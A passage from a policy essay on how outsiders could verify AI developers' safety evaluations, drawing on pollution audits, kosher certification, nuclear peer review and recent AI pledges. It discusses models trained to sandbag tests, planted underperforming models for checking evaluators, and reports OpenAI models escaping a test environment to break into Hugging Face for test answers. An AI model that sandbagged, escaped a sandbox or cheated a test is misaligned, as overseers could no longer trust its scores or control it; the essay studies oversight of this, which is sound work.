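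Random assignment is harder when few evaluators are qualified. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes rare expertise, and an evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work. For financial audits, where learning a client's books also takes time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. Developers would also have to give access to evaluators they hadn't chosen, which raises the risk of leaks. A short list of evaluators vetted in advance would reduce that risk without letting the developer make the final choice.

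The rechecks transfer least well to AI evaluations. Two competent chemists who sample a factory's waste water at about the same time should get similar pollution readings. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake or lied. Two evaluators who test the same AI model should also get similar scores, so a recheck would catch an evaluator that invented its results or barely ran the tests. But if the developer had trained the model to do badly, both evaluators would report similarly low scores in good faith.

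Plants in Gujarat could have misled even honest auditors, because the plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Unannounced rechecks helped because plants did not know when to expect them. Unannounced tests can catch an AI model trained to recognise tests only if they also look like ordinary use.

An AI fund could also measure evaluators' accuracy by giving them a mixture of normal models and models deliberately trained to underperform, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its exercise, and it could pay more to those who told them apart. This would apply a theoretical proposal by Rahman, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The fund would need no power over developers to do this. The payments would reward skill as well as honesty, and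 the results would give governments an estimate of how far to trust an evaluator's approval, which would be very little at the success rate of the Institute's exercise, one right answer in five.

Developers could adopt the fund and the planted models voluntarily, but other parts of the Gujarat reform depended on the state. Plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and the penalty for not filing a report was closure and the loss of water and electricity. The threat was credible because the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. A developer in a voluntary scheme could refuse an evaluator it disliked, withhold the training records or leave.

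Although audits were compulsory, between a quarter and a third of the plants in the experiment filed no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. A developer with something to hide could avoid a voluntary AI scheme even more easily, though if all its rivals had joined, its absence would give governments a reason to look at it more closely.

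## Private oversight that lasted: kosher food and nuclear power plants

Gujarat's reform needed a regulator that could cut off a factory's water and electricity. In the United States, makers of kosher food have let private inspectors into their factories for decades without that threat, and the owners of nuclear power plants let their peers inspect and grade the plants. The kosher inspectors even take their fees from the companies they inspect, as rating agencies do. Both systems seem to work fairly well, though each had a predecessor or a counterpart that didn't.

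### Kosher meat in New York, 1880s to 1930s

Kosher meat is a credence good, which means that customers can't tell whether they got what they paid for, even after eating it. Jewish law requires a trained slaughterer with a flawless blade, an inspection of the carcass for signs of serious illness, and the removal of blood within a set time. These requirements raise the price, but *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013) explains that a mistake or a shortcut doesn't show in the meat. A butcher could sell ordinary beef at the kosher price without the customer knowing.

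Many New York butchers sold nonkosher meat as kosher. In 1915, about 6,000 butchers in the city advertised kosher meat. An estimated 1,200 of them sold no kosher meat at all, and another 3,600 sold both kosher and nonkosher meat, which made substitution easy. In 1925, the city's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher wasn't, while community and industry groups put the figure at 50% to 65%.

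The trade had supervisors throughout this period, but they usually worked for the people they supervised. In 1933 investigators followed a delivery truck that had an oilcloth flap hiding the name of its owner, Branfman, a leading kosher delicatessen manufacturer. They caught the firm taking in thirteen barrels of non-kosher brisket. By one account, the rabbis who supervised the firm had been complicit for years and tried to cover up the problem even after the raid.

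Reformers in New York had already tried something like Gujarat's central fund. In 1888 an association of congregations brought Rabbi Jacob Joseph from Vilna to be the city's chief rabbi. It was to collect all supervision fees and pay him a fixed salary, so that no butcher would employ him. Butchers objected to a charge of one cent per chicken, and some turned to three rival rabbis. The association ran short of money and let a group of butchers pay Joseph's salary directly. In 1895 those butchers found cheaper supervision elsewhere and dropped him. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which had to accept the auditor the scheme assigned, New York's butchers were free to leave.

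Government inspectors achieved little more. A 1915 state law made kosher fraud a crime, and the city caught 57 butchers in two months of 1916. By the late 1930s, the city and state had only 16 inspectors for about 18,000 establishments, more than 1,100 each. Investigators had also found that some city inspectors demanded bribes.

The Kashruth Association, a body of rabbis formed with the mayor's encouragement, came closest to success. In 1934 it banned all poultry without its seal, but butchers and slaughterers ignored the ban. Then the slaughterers' union threatened to strike in support of the association, and the dealers gave in. The association reported in 1935 that 80% of the city's kosher poultry carried its seal.

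### What made certification reliable

Supervising kosher meat is slow and adds a lot to the cost of each pound, so a butcher saves a lot by cheating. Supervising packaged food costs much less per unit, because a factory needs an initial inspection and then visits that range from weekly to annual, and the cost is spread over hundreds of thousands of packages. In an article for the Cato Institute, Lytton argues that this lower unit cost greatly reduced the incentive for fraud.

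Certifiers also made honesty more profitable. From 1950 Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg of the Orthodox Union, now the largest American certifier, persuaded food companies that the mark would win them better shelf space in big cities. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in two months. A kosher market analyst attributes between 2% and 20% of a typical product's sales to certification. In the honesty condition, the gain from cheating (g) fell and the income that depended on trust (r) rose.

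#### Surprise visits

A company that wants the mark signs a contract. The Orthodox Union's contracts require companies to accept regular unscheduled visits, according to The Jewish Press (2013). OU Kosher's *Lo Basi Ella L'orer* cites an ancient precedent, a passage of the Talmud on wine made on someone else's premises, which accepts either a supervisor who sits and watches or one who arrives unannounced. It adds that the visits must come at unpredictable times.

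The arithmetic supports the Talmud's reliance on surprise visits. Suppose a factory uses a forbidden ingredient on one day in ten. An inspector who makes twelve surprise visits a year has about a 72% chance of catching it at least once. If the factory knows the dates in advance, the chance is close to zero.

#### Certifiers that depend on one another

One agency may certify ice cream that contains vanilla extract certified by another. If the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream, and the first agency has wrongly put its mark on it. The first agency therefore looks closely at how the other works and can refuse to accept its mark. The vanilla company would then lose customers, so it wants a certifier whose mark other agencies trust.

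The large agencies certify both ingredients and finished products, so they sometimes check one another. A scandal at one agency also tends to weaken confidence in all of them. Five agencies have more than 80% of the American market, and they share information through a trade association that has no formal power to punish anyone.

Two rating agencies that assess the same bond don't depend on each other in this way, because neither needs the other's rating to be right. This may be the most useful difference between the two industries. Kosher certifiers also compete for clients, but each would be harmed by a rival's lax standards.

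#### Buyers who look

Only about 8% of the 12 million Americans who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but that is still nearly a million people with a strong reason to care. They phone the agencies about a product labeled dairy-free that lists milk, or a mark that looks counterfeit, and they warn one another. They can't see inside a factory, so they would miss a well-hidden substitution. But they catch many careless mistakes, and a certifier that makes many of them is probably careless elsewhere too.

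Such scrutiny can affect a certifier's reputation only if buyers know who the certifier is. Food companies used to print a plain "K" on their packages. Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* notes that the letter gave buyers no information about the supervising rabbi, and that often there wasn't one. Today's agencies have their own symbols. If an agency withdraws its symbol from a product, the company loses the customers who looked for the symbol. An agency discredited by a scandal also loses clients.

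The kosher food company still chooses and pays its certifier. But it wants the trust of shoppers who prefer strict certifiers, whereas a Californian driver wants only a pass from the exhaust tester. Ordinary food-safety auditing lacks this incentive to choose a strict auditor, since few shoppers know who audited a factory. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before salmonella from its products killed nine people in 2008–2009.

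### What still goes wrong

Lytton writes in Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013) that kosher fraud is now "extremely rare". He is a careful historian, but his articles give no measured rate of fraud to compare with the 40% of 1925, and nobody has rechecked a random sample of kosher factories as researchers did in Gujarat. Some undetected cheating is likely, but fraud on the old scale would be hard to hide from so many buyers and rival agencies.

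One known failure occurred at Doheny Glatt Kosher Meat Market, the largest seller of kosher meat in Los Angeles. In March 2013, the day before Passover began, it emerged that the owner had been smuggling in repackaged meat of unknown origin. The supervisor had unlocked the door for deliveries and then left on personal business. Several restaurants then left the agency that supervised the market, the Rabbinical Council of California, for a local rival, according to Lytton's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food*. The council asked the Orthodox Union to audit its work at three restaurants. The Union reportedly did so for free, although one of its executives acknowledged that the two were competitors "to a degree".

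The fraud happened in a butcher's shop rather than a factory. Supervision is expensive in a butcher's shop and substituting non-kosher meat is profitable, which fits Lytton's explanation of why packaged food became reliable first. The fraud also suggests that certification might fail in a factory too if the gain from cheating were large enough.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators began to police one another because an accident had shown that any one of them could ruin the others. Unlike kosher food companies, they don't have shoppers who look for a symbol.

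On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. The operators there noticed in time, but no warning about it reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

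The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily stopped issuing new operating licences. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

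#### Inspections and grades

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, follow maintenance jobs, read records and question staff. The people on loan know from running reactors where a plant is likely to cut corners, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

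INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other utilities learn them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the institute, describes an annual meeting where executives heard in front of their peers how their plants compared. Most of them cared what the others thought, partly because a badly run plant was a danger to all of them.

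Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The utilities own the insurer, so they would all share the loss if it charged a careless member too little. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers.

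#### The regulator behind the institute

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left.

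Rees concluded that INPO owed much of its influence to the NRC. A utility that ignored its peers could expect harsher treatment from the NRC. INPO in turn made the regulator's job easier, since INPO's teams could discuss weak management frankly without having to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

Plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. James Ellis, then its chief executive, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by the time he spoke. INPO isn't the only reason, since the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, equipment and training improved, and owners found that reliable plants made more money.

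#### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002, workers repairing a leaking nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water, as Three Mile Island did.

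The acid had been causing corrosion for several years, during which both INPO's teams and the NRC's resident inspectors had visited the plant. Rust clogged the filters of air monitors so quickly that workers at one point changed them every other day, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits streaming down the vessel's lid. But the plant had a good reputation, and people inside and outside it found harmless explanations for these signs. Cripps and colleagues' theory predicts this sort of error, because one more bad sign does little to change a favourable opinion.

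The owner, FirstEnergy, also misled the regulator. Operators of other plants had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles in 2001, so the NRC asked for inspections by the end of that year. FirstEnergy persuaded the agency to wait until the following February. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements about earlier inspections to win the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million.

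Peer oversight failed to find corroded steel that anyone could have seen by cleaning the reactor lid and looking. A model that a developer has trained to underperform would be harder to spot. In both cases, inspectors also rely on the company's account of its past work, and FirstEnergy lied in its account.

### A club without penalties

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to a set of principles and adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely.

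In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked by checking whether its members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's total with the norm for factories of its size in the same line of business.

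Members didn't improve faster than companies outside the programme. If anything, they improved more slowly. Pollution fell across the industry in those years, so a member could truthfully report progress without doing better than non-members.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while others did the work. The association later required outside certification.

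Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found an even worse result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that participating plants had fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry's reputation, while almost nobody notices a somewhat dirtier factory. If so, an AI industry club might do more to prevent visible disasters than hidden sandbagging.

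### The planned standards body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to vet the most advanced models before release and to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers can't easily ignore FINRA because the law requires nearly all of them to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees FINRA itself.

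By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body among themselves, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

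The three companies first wanted federal oversight. When that plan stalled, they decided to go ahead without it, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 24, 2026). The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. The group had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza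 Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list.

Its powers of enforcement were also missing from the plan, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out. On the features that seem to matter most, it compares with the older schemes as follows:

| Scheme | Who inspects | Who takes part | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosher certification | The certifier's staff, unannounced | Companies that want the mark | The mark, and sales that depend on it |
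| INPO | Its own staff and people from other plants | Every US operator | Standing with peers, cheaper insurance, the regulator's patience |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No outsider | Members of the trade association | Very little |
| Planned AI body | Undecided | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not yet specified |

As it stands, the plan is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, but it improves on Responsible Care by providing for outside testing and qualified auditors from the start.

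#### Whether developers are hostages of each other

AI developers share a collective reputation, as German carmakers did. In the earlier example, a 5% risk of a rival's scandal cut the value of an honest developer's reputation from 100 to about 69. Oversight that halved this risk would raise the value to about 82, so the developer would benefit even if the oversight cost it 15% of the income it earns from being trusted. Each developer would prefer the others to pay, which is one reason INPO's universal membership is important.

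Meta and many makers of open-weight models are not expected to be among the first companies the AI body assesses. A scandal at one of them would hurt the body's members, even though they had no way to inspect that company. Members could also gain from a rival's scandal by taking its customers. The utilities that founded INPO were less tempted by this, because most had a regional monopoly and nothing to gain from another's accident.

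Kosher agencies show that rivals can watch each other if each relies on the others' work. Developers would rely on each other's evaluation results if they agreed to common limits like those Pachocki has proposed, because each would slow down only if it believed the others' scores were honest. Each would then have about as much reason to check a rival's scores as a kosher agency certifying ice cream has to check vanilla that a rival agency certified.

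#### Rivals as inspectors

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has gone further and called for leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have the skill to do this, and unlike an auditor who wants to be hired again, they would be pleased to find a hidden ability. But they would also be tempted to report one that wasn't there.

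Rivals inspecting an AI company would also need to see more than the finished model. INPO's visitors see how a plant is run, but an equivalent visit to an AI company would expose its most valuable secrets to competitors. A standards body could instead use permanent staff and bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave.

Surprise visits would help less at an AI developer than they do in a food factory. A factory that cheats has to keep bringing in the forbidden ingredient, whereas a developer might need only a few days to train a model to do badly on a test. If the training took three days a year, there would be only about a 9% chance that any of twelve surprise visits fell on one of those days. Inspectors would have to look for traces in records of past training, and arrive before anyone had time to alter the records.

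#### Where the force could come from

The kosher mark works because shoppers want it. An AI company's customers have little reason to care whether its model's low score for knowledge of pathogens is genuine, so a seal from the standards body would probably add little to sales. Governments, insurers or large corporate customers could make the seal matter more by refusing to deal with a company that had lost it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour unless, among other things, they have to fix the problems it finds.

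Giving the body more power brings a risk of misuse. Some critics quoted in 李's account worry that it could become a barrier to entry, particularly for makers of open-weight models. There is a precedent in the kosher trade. In 1916 the Kehillah, a community organisation that had tried to clean up New York's kosher meat, turned out to have been a partner in a poultry dealers' association accused of fixing prices. The district attorney concluded that the dealers had used the Kehillah to look respectable. An AI body that could shut companies out of the market would need rules that outsiders could read and a way to appeal its decisions.

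The federal government has so far asked for voluntary steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a pledge by six companies to hire outside auditors by December 31. Members of Congress want more, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could do for the AI body what the NRC did for INPO at Peach Bottom. It would also need access to the body's findings, because a government has no reason to believe the members if only they can see their grades.

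## How AI developers have fared after breaking public promises

As long as the planned standards body imposes no penalties, a developer that breaks a public promise mainly risks its reputation. That risk deters developers only if companies that broke promises have lost customers, staff or contracts, or faced legal trouble. AI developers have made many public promises since 2023 and have not kept them all. Some companies changed a promise openly, and others disagreed with their critics about what a promise required. Much less often, a company appears to have hidden something, as a developer would if it secretly lowered a model's scores.

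### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and reporting what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

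OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero and still have kept its word. Most commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some low scorers barely develop models of their own. The study therefore mainly shows whether outsiders could tell if companies had kept their promises. For almost half of the indicators, outsiders couldn't tell.

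The results for individual indicators fit Klein and Leffler's theory that firms deliver what it pays them to deliver:

| What the company agreed to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Test for all the risks the White House listed | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
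| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company told customers what its models could do, which also advertises them, but customers have little reason to ask about insider threats. A promise not to train models to underperform on evaluations is more like the commitments at the bottom of the table, because keeping it wins few sales. The White House commitments also carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

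### Llama 4 and the flattering score

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation and released a different one. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but not prominently enough to prevent confusion.

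Within days, people who had downloaded Maverick noticed that it wrote differently from the model on the leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its own rules. The released version later ranked 32nd.

Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved and sidelined their organisation, and that many of them had left. This is the clearest sign of negative consequences in any of these cases, but the misleading rank may not have been the main cause. Llama 4 also disappointed many users, and Zuckerberg might have been more forgiving if the model had been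 excellent.

The misreporting was easy to discover because it made Maverick look more capable. A high score leads people to try a model, and they are disappointed if it does worse than advertised. Rivals are happy to point out the difference. Anyone could also download Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard.

Customers aren't disappointed when a model scores falsely low on a dangerous ability. In one respect, such a score is easier to disprove than a falsely high one. A tester who can't reproduce a high score may have made a mistake, whereas a single clear demonstration shows that the ability exists, although someone has to produce it first.

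In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, writing from the perspective of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes how a high test score exposed a problem with Google's safety evaluations. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update materially improves a model. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

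Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after updating Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, Google spent that week citing safety evaluations of a weaker model than the one people were using. That would have misled outsiders in much the same way as sandbagging, even if no one had trained a model to underperform.

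The evidence is circumstantial because Deep Think also spends longer on each problem, which could explain part of the jump. Gallagher reports no penalty. Google published the impressive reasoning score because it was good advertising, and without that score outsiders might not have asked about the evaluations.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's reporting, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The pledge was central to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

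Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals.

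Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But under the honesty condition, a pledge to stop at a threshold raises the gain from a low score (g), and dropping the pledge lowers it. After the change, outsiders could reasonably trust Anthropic's evaluation results slightly more and its long-term commitments less.

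In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, told Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments." The institute also credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and with leading the industry in transparency.

Gallagher made a more specific objection, which concerned California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a second, thinner document to satisfy it. Anthropic calls this document its compliance framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company could therefore drop its strictest pledge without breaking the rules it had written for the regulator.

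Anthropic did not deceive anyone by announcing the change, so the reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to a lie. The change does show that a developer can withdraw even a prominent promise when competition makes it hard to keep. A developer could withdraw the promise about evaluations too, but this would hurt the developer more, because evaluators would immediately have reason to doubt its scores. Evaluators should ask the developer to announce any withdrawal before it changes its training, and to keep the promise in force for models it has already trained.

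### OpenAI and the meaning of its own rules

OpenAI has also loosened its rules openly. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported.

The 2026 dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its remaining rules. Its Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model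 without these safeguards.

OpenAI denied this. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, which it calls long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for the ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

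None of this suggests that OpenAI lowered a score. It treated the model as having High hacking capability although it wasn't sure the model had reached that level. It also counted refusals on biology tests as successes when judging whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that a refusal would not make the model look less able. But the dispute shows a gap in the promise, because a company that can decide what a threshold means after seeing the results may not need to lower them.

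Elon Musk's xAI interpreted one of its own limits just as narrowly. According to Gallagher, it said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A cluster of pollution readings just below the legal limit was a sign of false reports in Gujarat, but one score just below xAI's limit isn't enough to show that the result was manipulated.

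#### The Hugging Face break-in

The argument about OpenAI's framework resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to the hacking test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) cites several safety experts who said the models seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level. OpenAI says in the framework that it will "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

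OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had clearly crossed the threshold but conceded that the definition was open to dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to lack. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's judgement in February was wrong.

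In August OpenAI did slow the release of a different model, Astra. It said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the delay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

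OpenAI reported an alarming result about its own model and accepted a delay, which is the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a developer does even when keeping it sets the developer back. But OpenAI did so weeks after a break-in had made its models' hacking ability hard to deny. A developer that found the same ability in private would be more tempted to keep quiet.

### What the breaches cost

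The most visible consequences have been legal. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, and Alabama issued a subpoena. California followed with a subpoena in September and a lawsuit in November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

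These actions followed an attack on another company. The Midas Project's February complaint was only about a promise, and it led to no announced penalty. The state told Mission Local that even the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. A developer that lowered a score might therefore face little legal risk until someone used the hidden ability to do harm. Its old assurances could then become evidence against it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's complaint includes allegations of deceptive safety claims, so a false promise may cost a company money long after the company makes it.

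Anthropic's sales show little sign that customers punished it for dropping its pledge. The company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in mid-February 2026, shortly before the change, and Gallagher reported that it was nearing $20 billion soon afterwards. Most customers probably don't care, since the pledge made no difference to the product they were paying for.

But a company can grow and still earn substantially less than it would have. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 40% and would otherwise have grown by 45%, the change cost it $700 million a year, and nobody outside the company could have noticed. There is no evidence of such a loss, but it would be consistent with the growth figures.

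A company that breaks a promise could also find it harder to hire and keep researchers, because AI companies compete for a small number of them and some care a great deal about safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling very capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He soon joined Anthropic. A broken promise about evaluations might drive away researchers in the same way, but only those who knew about it, and if few did, outsiders might learn nothing from their departure.

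Government contracts are not a fully dependable incentive for developers to keep their promises. A government could, with good reason, refuse to buy from a developer that had misled it, but governments also want other things from AI companies. Anthropic dropped its pledge while the US Department of Defense was threatening the company, as the trade publication Enterprise AI World noted in its headline. The conflict was over limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on military uses of its models. The department was therefore pressuring a developer for sticking to its stated principles, even though a reputation for honesty depends on developers doing so.

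The causes of these gains and losses are hard to establish. Bachmann and colleagues could compare the German carmakers with others, but researchers have no comparable group of AI developers that kept every promise. There are only a few leading developers, demand for all of them has been growing quickly, and several weakened their promises within about a year of one another. The record also includes only breaches that outsiders discovered or companies announced. None is a proven case of a developer secretly lowering a dangerous-capability score, so there is no precedent for what a developer would lose if it were caught doing that.

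## Written assurances about training and ways to verify them

If an evaluator can't tell by testing whether a developer has secretly reduced a model's performance, it can at least ask the developer in writing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began doing this in 2025. That summer, OpenAI filled in a new "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

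METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the full text of a similar checklist. The report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument relied partly on Opus 4 being too unreliable at long, complex tasks to do much damage. That reasoning would have failed if someone had made the model look weaker than it was.

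### What METR asked Anthropic to confirm

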